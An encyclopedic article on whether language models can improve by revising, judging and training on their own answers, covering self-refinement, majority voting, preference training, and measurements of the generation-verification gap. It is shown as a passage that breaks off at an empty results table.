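# The limits of iterative self-refinement and self-rewarding in language models

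## How a model can generate, judge and revise its own work

Large language models learn to continue a text by training on very large collections of writing, and can then answer questions, write code and work through mathematics problems. Some researchers try to improve these models by applying them to their own output. In iterative self-refinement, a model writes an answer, criticises it and rewrites it, often several times. In self-rewarding, a model rates its own answers, and developers then train it to produce more like those it rated highly. Both methods save the cost of human graders and answer keys, but they depend on the model's own judgments, which may be wrong.

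In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good argued that a machine able to design better machines than people can would set off an "intelligence explosion", in which each machine builds a more capable successor. His argument, which is still disputed, assumes that a system can improve itself repeatedly, and to do that it needs some way to tell whether a change is an improvement. If the system's own judgment is good enough, the process needs little from outside except computing power. Otherwise, the pace depends on how fast outside tests, experiments and answer keys become available. Chen, Wang and Qu (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, surveyed 1,250 papers and found that nearly all of them study a more limited case, in which a system improves against a fixed evaluator and people audit the outcome.

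### Why one question gets both right and wrong answers

To generate an answer, a language model assigns a probability to every token (a word or part of a word) that could come next. A program draws one token according to those probabilities, and the two steps repeat until the answer is complete. A setting called the temperature controls the draw. At zero, the program always takes the most probable token. Higher temperatures make it take less probable tokens more often, so asking the same question ten times can produce ten different texts, some right and some wrong.

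*Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) tested Codex, an OpenAI model for writing code, on 164 hand-written programming problems. Each problem came with unit tests, which run the candidate code on chosen inputs and compare the results with the right ones. The probability that a single attempt passed the tests varied widely between problems. It was 0.9 for a function that adds 1 to every number in a list, 0.17 for one that sums the odd numbers in the even positions of a list, and 0.005 for one that undoes a simple letter-shuffling code.

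Pass@1 is the chance that one sampled answer is right, so Codex's pass@1 on the odd-numbers problem is 0.17. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is right. If attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability p, pass@k equals 1 − (1 − p)^k. Ten attempts at the odd-numbers problem therefore succeed at least once about 84% of the time, and a hundred attempts at the shuffling problem about 39%. Over the whole set, Codex solved 28.8% of the problems with one attempt each and 70.2% with a hundred.

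In practice p has to be estimated, and putting the estimate into the formula gives results that are too low on average. Researchers instead draw n answers, count the c correct ones, and calculate the share of all possible groups of k answers that contain at least one correct answer. If one of four answers is correct, three of the six possible pairs contain it, so pass@2 is 0.5. Putting the estimate p = 1/4 into the formula gives 0.44.

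Pass@k doesn't specify how to pick out the correct answer. Chen, Tworek and colleagues compared two ways of doing so, using a version of Codex further trained on correct functions. With one attempt per problem, the model solved 37.7% of problems. With a hundred attempts per problem, it solved 77.5% when unit tests chose among them, and 44.5% when the researchers took the attempt to which the model had given the highest average probability per token. Choosing by the model's own probabilities therefore achieved about a sixth of the gain from choosing by unit tests.

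### The four steps of a loop

Every method of self-refinement or self-rewarding is built from the same few steps:

1. Generate: the model samples one or more answers to a prompt.
2. Judge: something rates the answers or points out what is wrong with them.
3. Select or revise: a program keeps the better answers, or the model rewrites a poor one in the light of the criticism.
4. Update: a training procedure changes the model's weights, the numbers that fix its probabilities, so that answers like the chosen ones become more likely.

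*Self-Refine* (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, 2023) uses one model with three prompts. The first asks for an answer. The second asks for feedback on that answer and includes examples of feedback that identifies a particular fault and a remedy. The third asks for a new answer and includes the earlier drafts and feedback, so that the model is less likely to repeat a mistake. The feedback and revision steps repeat until the feedback contains a stop signal or the process reaches a limit, which Madaan and colleagues set at four rounds. In one example, the model adds up the numbers from 1 to n one at a time, remarks that this is slow and that a formula exists, and returns n(n + 1)/2.

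The improvement lasts only as long as the conversation because the model's weights have not changed, so the next person to ask for the same function may get the slow version first. Training adds the fourth step, updating the weights, which changes the model's likely answers to every later question, including questions not used in training. Self-training means updating a model on outputs it generated, regardless of who or what selected them. Self-rewarding is the special case where the outputs are selected using the model's own ratings.

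Yang, Xerri and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models*, apply the word "self" to any automated loop that runs without continuous human supervision, even one with a separate teacher model or an outside checker. Chen, Wang and Qu likewise call a loop closed when no human reviews it. In the stricter sense relevant to Good's argument, a loop is closed only if the model in training produces every answer, rating and correction. By this definition, a loop that runs unattended but uses a proof checker (a program that tests each step of a formal proof) is automatic but not closed.

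### What does the judging

A verifier is whatever decides whether an answer is right. Verifiers differ mainly in whether they rely on the model's own judgment or on external feedback, a signal the model does not produce. Examples of external feedback include an error message from running the model's code, a mark from a teacher and a criticism from a stronger model. *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) calls revision without external feedback "intrinsic self-correction".

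An oracle is a verifier that uses the true answers. For example, an experimenter acts as an oracle by checking the model's work against an answer key and stopping the revision as soon as the model gets the sum right. Huang and colleagues point out that someone with the key has little reason to ask the model, so an oracle's score is useful as an upper limit for comparison but doesn't show how well the method works in use.

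Majority vote samples many answers from the model and picks the most common one, without checking whether any of them makes sense. If five attempts at a problem give $18, $18, $26, $18 and $14, the vote returns $18. *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2022) introduced the method under the name self-consistency. PaLM, a Google model, solved 56.5% of GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, with a single best-guess answer and 74.4% with a vote over 40 samples.

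The textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) explains that voting works because many different lines of argument lead to the one right answer, while mistakes tend to differ from one another. A vote can therefore succeed even when the model is usually wrong. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of a model that is right 30% of the time. If the other 70% is split evenly among seven wrong answers, each gets 10%, and the right answer wins any large vote. But if one wrong answer, perhaps from a common misreading, gets 40%, that answer wins instead, and more samples only make the wrong result more certain.

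A vote also cannot find a right answer that appears rarely. In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) drew up to 10,000 answers to each of 128 competition-style mathematics problems from a small open model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct. An oracle that counted a problem as solved if any sample had the right final answer gave a score of 82.9% at 100 samples and 98.44% at 10,000. Over the same range, majority voting and reward models (separate networks that score answers) improved at best from 40.50% to 41.41%. The oracle's score somewhat overstates the model's ability, since it includes right answers reached by bad reasoning. Even so, at 10,000 samples more than half of the problems had a right final answer that neither method picked out.

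### Three ways to change the weights

Fine-tuning continues a model's training on a smaller set of chosen examples. It raises the probability that the model assigns to each token of each example, which makes the model more likely to produce similar text. OpenAI made Codex by fine-tuning GPT models on 159 gigabytes of public Python code. With one attempt at each of the 164 programming problems, a GPT model with 12 billion weights solved none, while Codex at the same size solved 28.8%. In self-training, the examples are answers that the model wrote and a verifier approved.

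Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a model on preference pairs. Each pair is two answers to the same prompt with the better one marked, such as two summaries of an article of which a reader prefers the shorter. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) defines an answer's score as a constant times the logarithm of the ratio of its probability under the model being trained to its probability under the starting model. Training raises the preferred answer's score relative to the other's and gives the most weight to pairs that the scores still rank wrongly. Earlier methods first built a reward model from the comparisons and then trained against it, but DPO does not need a reward model. A pair records only which answer is better, so both answers can be wrong. In self-rewarding, the model writes the answers and also marks the better one.

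Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards trains a model on answers that a program can check. The name comes from *Tulu 3* (2024), which describes how to train an openly documented family of models. The model samples answers, and a program compares each final answer with the key, giving 10 points for a right answer and none for a wrong one. Training then increases the expected points, minus a penalty for straying far from the starting model. *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) uses a similar scheme that grades each answer relative to 16 attempts at the same question. If 4 of the 16 are right, each right one gets a weight of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. If all 16 get the same mark, the model learns nothing from correctness on that question. The resulting model, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, went from 15.6% to 77.9% pass@1 on AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition for strong school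 students, and a majority vote over its answers reached 86.7%.

### The puzzle of self-correction

If a model can correct itself, Huang and colleagues ask, "why doesn't it simply offer the correct answer in its initial attempt?"

A model may be able to improve its own work because checking an answer can be easier than finding one. Few people can quickly find two whole numbers above 1 whose product is 8,633, but anyone can multiply 89 by 97 to check that answer. Similarly, Madaan and colleagues asked models to write a sentence that includes up to 30 given concepts. A first draft can easily omit a few, and a second look can find which are missing. A model also writes from left to right, so its early choices constrain what follows, whereas a critic sees the finished text. There is also reason to expect a model's usual answer to be worse than the best answer it could recognise, because training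 on human text teaches it to reproduce that text, errors included. Rafailov and colleagues point out that if half of all people believe a misconception, nobody wants a model to assert it half the time.

One reason to doubt that a model can judge its own work is that the same weights produce both the answer and the judgment. A model that misreads a problem when solving it may misread it in the same way when checking. Huang and colleagues also argue that, for a well-trained model with a good prompt, the first response should already be the best available. On this view, asking the model to reconsider adds nothing relevant to the question and may pull it away from a right answer. Wang and colleagues had earlier found that PaLM gave its various solutions to a problem nearly equal probabilities, and they concluded that the model could not distinguish well between its correct and wrong solutions.

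Huang and colleagues' argument is weaker when a model's answers are random draws. Codex got the odd-numbers problem right 17% of the time, so its first attempt was usually not the best it could produce. Even a poor judge would have helped if it was more likely to approve Codex's right answers than its wrong ones. Suppose a model is right with probability p and, when checking its own answers, approves right ones with probability a and wrong ones with probability b. The share of approved answers that are right is pa / (pa + (1 − p)b), which exceeds p exactly when a exceeds b. If p is 0.3, a is 0.9 and b is 0.3, accuracy rises from 30% to 56%, and this 26-point rise is the generation-verification gap. If a and b are equal, accuracy stays at 30%, however many answers the model samples and checks.

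Madaan and colleagues found that ChatGPT solved 74.8% of math word problems on its first attempt, and that its feedback on its own answers was "everything looks good" in 94% of cases. If both figures cover the same problems, the model approved at least three quarters of its wrong answers. In that case, revision could have added at most six percentage points, even if the model had objected only to wrong answers and corrected each one, and it actually added 0.2.

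## Asking a model to revise its own answer

Madaan and colleagues tested self-refinement on seven tasks. It added between 3.6 and 49.2 points on all of them except mathematics, with no training and no outside judge in the loop. The table gives the scores of three OpenAI models for the first draft and the final revision.

| Task | What the score measures | GPT-3.5 | ChatGPT | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
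| Dialogue response | Judges' preference | 36.4 → 63.6 | 40.1 → 59.9 | 25.4 → 74.6 |
| Sentiment reversal | Judges' preference | 8.8 → 30.4 | 11.4 → 43.2 | 3.8 → 36.2 |
| Acronym generation | Judges' preference | 41.6 → 56.4 | 27.2 → 37.2 | 30.4 → 56.0 |
| Code readability | Variables with apt names (%) | 37.4 → 51.3 | 27.7 → 63.1 | 27.4 → 56.2 |
| Constrained generation | Required concepts included (%) | 28.0 → 37.0 | 44.0 → 67.0 | 15.0 → 45.0 |
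| Code optimisation | Programs made faster (%) | 14.8 → 23.0 | 23.9 → 27.5 | 27.3 → 36.0 |
| Maths problems | Problems solved (%) | 64.1 → 64.1 | 74.8 → 75.0 | 92.9 → 93.1 |

These scores are in different units. No automatic measure exists for a good reply or a good acronym, so people compared the draft with the revision without knowing which was which, and GPT-4 made further comparisons in their place. The two figures in the dialogue row always add up to 100, so each is the share of comparisons that one version won. Judges preferred GPT-4's revised replies about three times in four, which is a clear win but doesn't mean the replies were three times as good. The average gain of about 20 points that Madaan and colleagues reported combines these preference margins with percentages of problems solved.

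To measure the effect of feedback, Self-Refine also tested its revision loop with vague feedback ("improve the efficiency of the code") and with none. ChatGPT sped up 23.9% of programs on its first attempt, 24.8% after revising without feedback, 26.0% with vague feedback and 27.5% with specific feedback that named a fault and a remedy. In sentiment reversal, where the model rewrites a text to express the opposite opinion, the score was 43.2 with specific feedback and zero without feedback.

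Averaged over the three models, the share of required concepts that appeared in the constrained text rose from 29.0% to 40.3%, 46.7% and 49.7% after the first, second and third rounds, so each round added roughly half as much as the one before.

Revision usually failed because the feedback was poor. Madaan and colleagues examined 35 failures from the maths and code tasks. The feedback put the error in the wrong place in 33% of them and proposed an unsuitable fix in 61%. The model mishandled good feedback in only 6%. The sample is small, but another of their tests supports this. When an outside source told the model whether its maths answer was wrong, the gain from revision rose from almost nothing to more than five points.

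### With the answer key and without it

Kim et al. and Shinn et al. had reported large gains from self-correction on reasoning problems, but their programs used the correct answers to decide when a model should stop revising. Huang et al. repeated the experiments, first with those answers and then without them.

The researchers used three sets of questions: the 1,319 school word problems in GSM8K, 1,221 multiple-choice questions from CommonSenseQA, and 100 questions from HotpotQA that require a model to combine several facts from memory. The model answered, reviewed its answer, and then used the review to answer again, for at most two rounds. The researchers tested GPT-3.5 on every question but, to save money, tested the other models on only 200 randomly chosen questions from each of the two larger sets.

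| Model and questions | First answer | One revision | Two revisions | With the key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9 | 75.1 | 74.7 | 84.3 |
| GPT-3.5, CommonSenseQA | 75.8 | 38.1 | 41.8 | 89.7 |
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5 | 91.5 | 89.0 | 97.5 |
| GPT-4, CommonSenseQA | 82.0 | 79.5 | 80.0 | 85.5 |
| GPT-4-Turbo, GSM8K | 91.5 | 88.0 | 90.0 | not tested |
| GPT-4-Turbo, CommonSenseQA | 84.0 | 81.5 | 83.0 | not tested |
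| Llama-2 (70B), GSM8K | 62.0 | 43.5 | 36.5 | not tested |
| Llama-2 (70B), CommonSenseQA | 64.0 | 37.5 | 36.5 | not tested |

Every score rose with the answer key and fell without it. On HotpotQA, GPT-4 likewise went from 49 to 59 with the key and from 49 to 43 without it.

Because the program uses the answer key to stop once an answer is right, accuracy can only stay level or rise, however poor the revisions are. CommonSenseQA offers five options per question, and GPT-3.5 initially got 24.2% of the questions wrong. Two different random guesses among the remaining four options would include the right one half the time, raising accuracy to 87.9%. GPT-3.5 reached 89.7%, so guessing could account for most of its apparent self-correction.

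Some of the drops in accuracy without the answer key are stronger evidence than others. With 200 questions, each one is worth half a percentage point. GPT-4-Turbo's drops in the table are between two and seven questions, which could easily be chance. GPT-4's drop on GSM8K is a net loss of 13 questions, and Llama-2's is 51.

The wording of the review prompt also played a part. Huang and colleagues took theirs from Kim and colleagues, and it reads "Review your previous answer and find problems with your answer", which implies that there are some. In one example, GPT-3.5 correctly calculated that a man who eats two yogurts a day, at four for $5, spends $75 in 30 days. When told to find problems, it wrongly said it had made a mistake in its calculation. Models were especially prone to switch from right to wrong answers on multiple-choice questions, because the wrong options are usually related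 to the question and give a model pressed to change its answer a plausible alternative.

Huang and colleagues therefore tried three more neutral instructions on GPT-4-Turbo and Llama-2, one of which told the model to assume that its answer "could be either correct or incorrect". After two rounds, GPT-4-Turbo scored 90.0% or 91.0% on the GSM8K maths problems, depending on the instruction, which was at most three questions below its first attempt. Llama-2, the weaker model, still fell from 62.0% to between 30.5% and 41.5%.

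### When a revision pays

Whether revision helps depends on three quantities. Let a be the share of first answers that are right, r the share of wrong answers that revision fixes, and d the share of right answers that it breaks. (Here a is an accuracy, not a rate of approval.) Wrong answers make up 1 − a of the total, so revision gains (1 − a)r. Right answers make up a, so revision loses ad. The net change in accuracy is

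(1 − a)r − ad,

which is positive only when r/d is greater than a/(1 − a).

A model that is right half the time improves by revising only if it fixes wrong answers at a higher rate than it breaks right ones. A model that is right 90% of the time must fix wrong answers at more than nine times the rate at which it breaks right ones, because it has nine times as many right answers to lose. With the answer key, GPT-3.5 fixed about 35% of its wrong answers on GSM8K. A model with 90% accuracy that fixed errors at that rate would have to break fewer than 4% of its right answers to improve.

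An answer key turned losses into gains because it sets d to zero. Without a key, the formula gives a minimum for how many right answers the models lost. GPT-4 got nine of its 200 GSM8K questions wrong at first and 22 wrong after revision, so it changed at least 13 right answers to wrong ones. Fixing all nine original errors would not have made up for that. On CommonSenseQA, GPT-3.5 lost almost half of its right answers after one revision, or more if it also fixed any wrong ones.

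If every round corrects the same fraction r of wrong answers and spoils the same fraction d of right ones, accuracy approaches r/(r + d) wherever it starts. With r = 0.3 and d = 0.1, that level is 75%. A model that begins at 50% climbs to 60% and then 66%, while one that begins at 90% drops to 84% and then about 80%. The changes get smaller each round, as they do for Llama-2 on GSM8K, which loses 18.5 points in the first round and 7 in the second. Real rates need not be constant, since the answers that are easiest to overturn tend to change first, but the formula shows why more rounds don't help when the first one lowers accuracy.

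### Equal effort and a fair first prompt

Revision also takes more calls to the model than a single answer, three for one round and five for two. Those calls could instead be used for extra attempts at the question. Huang and colleagues compared extra attempts with multi-agent debate, a method in which several copies of a model answer a question, read one another's answers and then answer again. Du and colleagues had reported gains from debate on 100 GSM8K problems. Huang and colleagues ran the same procedure, with three copies of GPT-3.5, on all 1,319 test problems.

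A single answer was right 76.7% of the time. Debate reached 83.2% after one round, which uses six responses, and 83.0% after two rounds, which use nine. A majority vote over the same number of independent responses did better, scoring 85.3% with six and 88.2% with nine. Huang and colleagues concluded that debate works as a kind of vote in which the models themselves do the tallying. Debate may do worse than a majority vote because copies that have read each other's answers no longer make independent mistakes, so each further response adds less information than a fresh sample would.

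In the constrained-generation task, Madaan and colleagues' first prompt didn't clearly say that every given concept had to appear, although the feedback step included a check for missing ones. When Huang and colleagues reran the experiment on a version of GPT-3.5, the share of concepts included rose from 53.0% to 61.1% over seven calls. When they added a sentence to the first prompt asking for a paragraph that included all of the concepts, the model included 81.8% in one call. Applying the original self-correction procedure to those drafts lowered the share to 75.1%.

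Madaan and colleagues tested whether revising an answer beat sampling more answers, and found that people preferred one revised output to all four of ChatGPT's unrevised attempts. This is one of the better arguments for Self-Refine, but it is weaker if the first prompt leaves out a requirement that the model receives only when it revises. All four attempts can then miss that requirement, so the comparison doesn't separate the benefit of revising from the benefit of being told the requirement.

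Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?*, looked for both problems in the literature up to May 2024. They argued that a study of self-correction should start from the best first answer the model can produce with the information available to it. Several successful studies had not done this. In some, the program used the true answers. In others, the experimenters tried to remove harmful content from answers without first telling the model to avoid it. For some Self-Refine tasks, the examples in the first prompt didn't match the task, but those in the revision prompts did. Kamoi and colleagues found no major study in which a model's feedback on its own answers improved them in general tasks under fair conditions.

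They found an absence of evidence and noted that most experiments had used simple feedback prompts that could be improved. They also argued that researchers who report that self-correction fails should have tried strong prompts for the feedback as well as for the first answer.

### Where revision does help

Kamoi and colleagues expected unaided revision to work on tasks that are much easier to check than to do, such as naming several politicians who were born in New York. A model that writes the whole list at once may include someone who only worked there, but it can then ask itself where each person was born. Chain-of-Verification, a method by Dhuliawala and colleagues, breaks the checking into small questions like these. In the formula's terms, separate questions make it easier to remove a wrong item (a high r) without changing the right ones (a low d).

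Kamoi and colleagues put constrained generation in the same class, because anyone can check whether a sentence contains five given words. Yet when GPT-3.5 revised the better drafts it had written with Huang and colleagues' prompt, it included fewer of the required words. Even when a program can easily check an answer, a language model may not check it reliably or fix it without dropping something else. Still, Chen, Wang and Qu later cited a task-sensitive analysis in which intrinsic self-correction kept some value for explicit, checkable constraints, more than for open-ended reasoning.

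Prose style is the other area where revision is worthwhile. In *What Does LLM Refinement Actually Improve?*, Tan, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had nine models translate literary texts in seven language pairs and revise their own translations up to four times. The models ranged from a small version of Alibaba's open model Qwen2.5 to OpenAI's GPT-5.2. Professional translators marked errors by type and severity in more than a million words translated by four of the models.

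When simply asked to improve the translation, all four models scored higher overall. GPT-5.2 gained 6.5 points for style and terminology and 0.7 for fluency, but lost 1.2 for accuracy, meaning faithfulness to the original. DeepSeek-V3 gained 6.6 for style and terminology and 1.6 for fluency, but lost 0.6 for accuracy. Only GPT-OSS-120B became more accurate, by 3.0 points. Its drafts had been by far the least accurate, so it had the most errors to fix and the fewest correct passages to spoil.

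Revision did better in a side-by-side comparison on DeepSeek-V3. Translators preferred the revision for fluency in 76.5% of passages and the draft in 2.0%. For accuracy, they preferred the revision in 50.0% and the draft in 15.7%, and had no preference in the rest. Most of the accuracy advantage came from Spanish, where translators preferred the revision in 37 of the 40 passages on which they had a preference. In German they preferred it in 14 of 27, close to an even split.

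Tan and colleagues tested whether a model revises its own translation as a human editor would, by finding the doubtful passages and fixing them. They checked whether the words the model changed were those to which it had originally given low probability, and found that the probabilities predicted the changes no better than chance. Revision also made the text more probable as writing in the target language, but often less probable as a translation of the source.

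Tan and colleagues then had models revise each other's drafts, with a separate Claude model scoring the results. DeepSeek-V3's drafts scored 85.7 but fell to 75.9 after a single revision by the smallest Qwen2.5 model, while DeepSeek-V3 raised the small model's drafts from 64.8 to 83.1. When each model revised its own drafts four times, the gains were only 3.6 and 2.8 points. They concluded that a revising model moves a text toward the way it would itself write, while staying anchored to the existing draft. This helps a lot when the reviser is stronger than the author, but much less when they are the same model.

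Tan and colleagues also found that simply asking the model to revise worked as well as or better than asking it to list its errors first. Madaan and colleagues, in contrast, had earlier found that specific feedback helped more than vague feedback. Both results may hold if specific feedback helps only when it is correct. DeepSeek-V3's list of its own errors overlapped little with the separate judge's list.

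### Tests on newer models

The 2023 reasoning results are dated because developers have since replaced the models that Huang and colleagues tested. GPT-4 also already solved nearly all of GSM8K, which left little room for improvement. The break-even condition holds for any model, but researchers have to measure r and d again for each one. Developers now also train some models to notice and repair their mistakes while reasoning. OpenAI's o1, released in 2024, was an early example. Such a model has often already revised its answer before a user asks it to. *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (2026) includes models of this kind and measures what one more explicit revision adds, but its design cannot isolate the effect of the reasoning training.

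Researchers have also become more careful about prompts. The prompt in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (2026) tells the critic not to assume the answer is right or wrong, and to report an error only if it can identify a specific mistake. This should lower d compared with an instruction to find problems, but it may also lower r, since a model that doubts an answer but cannot identify a specific mistake will leave it unchanged.

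Chen, Wang and Qu found that by mid-2026 papers on intrinsic self-correction had become rare, and that nearly every new system got its feedback from outside the model, for example by running code, retrieving documents or calling a solver.

Igitkhanian and Arakelyan (2026), in *More Yap Less Meaning*, ran a deliberately easy test of self-revision on eight small models, with 1.5 to 8 billion weights, using five sets of arithmetic and logic problems. When a model answered wrongly, they showed it its faulty reasoning and the true answer. The model then wrote itself a hint that was not allowed to reveal the answer, and tried the question again with the hint. Accuracy rose by an average of 4.4 points. Models trained for reasoning gained no more than the others. Longer hints went with smaller gains, often because the model had begun to repeat itself or to invent a continuation of the problem.

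Only wrong answers got a second try, so this loop could not turn right answers into wrong ones. Igitkhanian and Arakelyan argued that a model that cannot explain its mistake when shown the correct answer is unlikely to do so without it. The argument is reasonable but not conclusive, because writing a useful hint that conceals the answer is a separate skill, which a model doesn't need when it revises its work directly. Even 4.4 points may overstate the hints' effect, since a second attempt will sometimes succeed by luck. The researchers noted that they tested only small models.

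Once an outside verifier is available, revising can be better than starting afresh. *A Training-Free Regeneration Paradigm* (Li, Wu and Boulet, 2026) compared two methods on nine sets of problems, both with access to an answer key. In Reflexion, the method of Shinn and colleagues, the model reflected on each wrong answer and tried again, up to three times. In the other method, the model made three fresh attempts, and a problem counted as solved if any of them matched the key. GPT-3.5 averaged 70.7% with reflection and 67.3% with fresh attempts, and Llama 3.1 8B averaged 73.3% and 69.1%. Some of the difference comes from questions where learning that an answer is wrong reveals the right one, such as whether a coin is heads up after a series of flips. On the GSM8K problems, where it does not, reflection led by one point with GPT-3.5 and had no lead with Llama.

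Outside criticism doesn't guarantee a good revision either, even for much stronger models. *Improving Interactive In-Context Learning from Natural Language Feedback* (2026) tested GPT-5 and three Gemini 2.5 models on hard problems in mathematics, programming and abstract reasoning, with a teacher commenting on their attempts over several turns. The models made only limited use of the comments. GPT-5 did better than Gemini 2.5 Pro, and the larger Gemini models tended to do better than the smaller ones. Because the teacher judged the attempts, the remaining weakness was in acting on the feedback. That step accounted for only 6% of the failures that Madaan and colleagues examined on easier tasks.

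Intrinsic self-correction may not get easier as models become more capable. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) reports a finding by another researcher, Li, that weaker models correct their own errors at a higher rate than stronger ones, whose remaining errors are deeper. To improve, a model with 95% accuracy must fix wrong answers at more than 19 times the rate at which it breaks right ones, and if Li's finding holds generally, its remaining wrong answers are the ones it is least able to fix. It could still improve if it almost never changed a right answer, but that requires it to distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones.

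## Whether a model can tell its right answers from its wrong ones

Revision, picking the best of many samples, and training a model on its own ratings all depend on how well the model judges its own answers. Researchers can test this skill separately by collecting a model's answers, asking the model which ones are right, and comparing its judgments with an answer key.

### How much a judge adds

Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, measured a judge by how much its verdicts improve a set of answers. They defined the generation-verification gap as

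gap(f, g) = J(f[w(û_g)]) − J(f)

Here f is the model that answers and g is the model that judges. J(f) is the average score of f's answers, which for maths problems is their accuracy. The judge's rating of an answer is û_g, and w turns the rating into a weight, such as 1 for an answer rated 8 or higher and 0 for any other. The expression f[w(û_g)] denotes f's answers after this weighting. With weights of 0 and 1, the gap is the accuracy of the answers the judge keeps minus the accuracy of all answers. In a closed loop, f and g are the same model.

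Suppose a model answers a question 100 times and gets it right 40 times. It then judges its own answers, accepting 80% of the right ones and 40% of the wrong ones, so it keeps 32 right answers and 24 wrong ones. This raises the share of right answers from 40% to 57%, even though the model rejected eight right answers and accepted many wrong ones.

The judge helped because it accepted right answers at twice the rate of wrong ones, which doubled the odds of a right answer from 40:60 to 80:60. Only the ratio of the two rates matters for accuracy. A stricter judge that accepted 8% of right answers and 4% of wrong ones would also reach 57%, but the model would have to write ten times as many answers to get the same number of accepted ones.

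A model that is 99% accurate can gain at most one percentage point, however good its judge. Song and colleagues therefore also calculated a relative gap, which divides the gain on each question by the gain that a perfect judge would give. In the example, the gain is 17 of a possible 60 points, or 29%.

### Where the gap appears

Song and colleagues sampled 128 answers to each GSM8K problem from each of 21 open base models, which are trained to continue text but not to act as assistants. The models had between 0.5 billion and 72 billion weights. Each model judged each of its own answers once. When the models wrote a short justification before a yes-or-no verdict, the answers they approved were at most 4.1 percentage points more accurate than all their answers taken together. For Qwen-1.5 72B, accuracy rose from 74.6% to 78.1%, so more than a fifth of the answers it approved were still wrong.

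The smallest models had almost no gap. Qwen-1.5 0.5B and Llama-2 7B each solved about 11% of the problems, and their verdicts raised that figure by less than a quarter of a percentage point. The relative gap tended to rise with the computation used in a model's original training. In the Qwen-1.5 family, it rose from zero for the smallest model to 22% for the largest, with a dip in between.

How the model was asked to judge its answers made a large difference. Instead of requesting a written verdict, Song and colleagues measured the probability the model gave to the word "Correct" and kept the highest-rated answers. This added 7.5 points for Yi-1.5 9B but took 5.6 points away from Qwen-1.5 14B. They also had some models judge others. Larger judges produced larger gains, but larger models' answers were harder to judge, so using a small model to check a large one did not always help.

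On 288 four-by-four sudoku puzzles, most models gained nothing from using their own verdicts to select answers, even though anyone can check a finished grid by looking for repeated numbers. The exception was Qwen-2 72B, which solved 8.8% of the puzzles and gained 17 percentage points from selection. Song and colleagues suggested that most models had seen plenty of checked mathematics in training but few checked sudokus. This is a guess made after the fact, but it fits the results better than the idea that checking is always easier than solving.

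On 3,610 trivia questions, the gap was below one point or negative for every model, including those that answered more than 40% of the questions correctly. Song and colleagues reasoned that a model either learned the fact in training or didn't, and that the judge has no other information to use.

They then repeated the loop, training each of four Qwen-1.5 models on the GSM8K answers it had approved. The gap fell almost to zero within two or three rounds, about equally fast in the 7-billion- and 72-billion-parameter models. In the first round, accuracy in the two smaller models rose by more than selection could explain, because training had also taught them to put the final answer in the required format. Someone who measured only accuracy, and not the gap, would mistake that extra rise for an improvement in mathematics.

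The worked example shows one reason the gap can close. If the model learns to reproduce the selected answers perfectly, it will be right 57% of the time and produce only answers that its judge has approved. A judge that always gives the same verdict on the same answer would approve all of them again, so further selection would add nothing, though a judge whose verdicts vary could still remove some of the wrong ones.

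### Asking the judge again

A model's verdict is randomly sampled like any other text, so a loop can collect several verdicts on each answer and follow the majority. Suppose the errors of the judge in the example are independent from one vote to the next. With a single vote, 57% of accepted answers are right. Following the majority of five votes raises this to 66%, of 25 votes to 81%, and of 101 votes to 97%. Each right answer gets about four approving votes in five and each wrong one about two in five, so with enough votes nearly all the right answers are accepted and nearly all the wrong ones are rejected.

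If the judge approves the same 40% of wrong answers every time, perhaps because they contain a misreading that it shares, and rejects the same 20% of right ones, then 101 votes give the same result as one, and the share of accepted answers that are right stays at 57%. Real judges are likely to fall between these cases. If a judge approves 30% of wrong answers on every vote and each of the other wrong answers one time in seven, it still approves 40% on average. Even if voting led it to accept every right answer, the share of accepted answers that are right could not pass 69%.

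Song and colleagues measured how much a model's verdicts vary by asking for 64 on each of eight answers to every GSM8K problem. The variance is 0 if all 64 verdicts agree and 0.25 if they split evenly, and for the larger models it was close to 0 on most answers. More than a fifth of the answers that Qwen-1.5 72B approved were wrong, and because its verdicts rarely changed, asking again would have removed few of them.

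Different ways of asking produced more varied errors. Song and colleagues compared three methods: the probability of "Correct", a written yes-or-no verdict and a written score out of ten. The methods agreed only loosely. For Qwen-2 7B they gave gaps of 4.7, 2.4 and 2.0 points, and keeping only the answers that passed all three gave a gap of 5.5. But adding a judge doesn't help if it is worse than chance. Qwen-1.5 14B gained 2.5 points when its two written methods had to agree, and lost 5.6 when the probability method had to agree as well.

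A second model's errors aren't independent of the first's either. *The Future of Facts* (Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre, 2026) tested whether OpenAI's GPT 5.4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash could tell true statements about past events from false ones. Both models accepted the same false basketball score in 17% of cases, 2.3 times as often as they would if their errors were independent. For false stock-market prices, they were wrong together 3.3 times as often as expected by chance, though each model was usually right.

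### GPT-4 as a checker of puzzles and plans

*On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models* (Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati, 2024) uses problems where a simple program can check any answer. In Game of 24, the solver combines four numbers with arithmetic to make 24. In graph colouring, the solver colours a set of points so that no two connected points have the same colour. In Blocksworld, the solver finds a sequence of moves that rearranges a stack of blocks. Mystery Blocksworld is the same task with the familiar words disguised.

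GPT-4 answered 100 problems of each kind and then checked each answer in a separate prompt. If it rejected an answer, it tried again with all its earlier attempts and criticisms in the prompt, for up to 15 rounds. The researchers also ran the loop with the program checking the answers and telling GPT-4 only whether they were wrong. In another version, GPT-4 made up to 15 fresh attempts with no feedback, and the program stopped it when an answer was right. To test GPT-4's checking separately, the researchers had it judge 4,100 proposed answers in Game of 24 and 500 in each of the other tasks.

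| | Game of 24 | Graph colouring | Blocksworld | Mystery Blocksworld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
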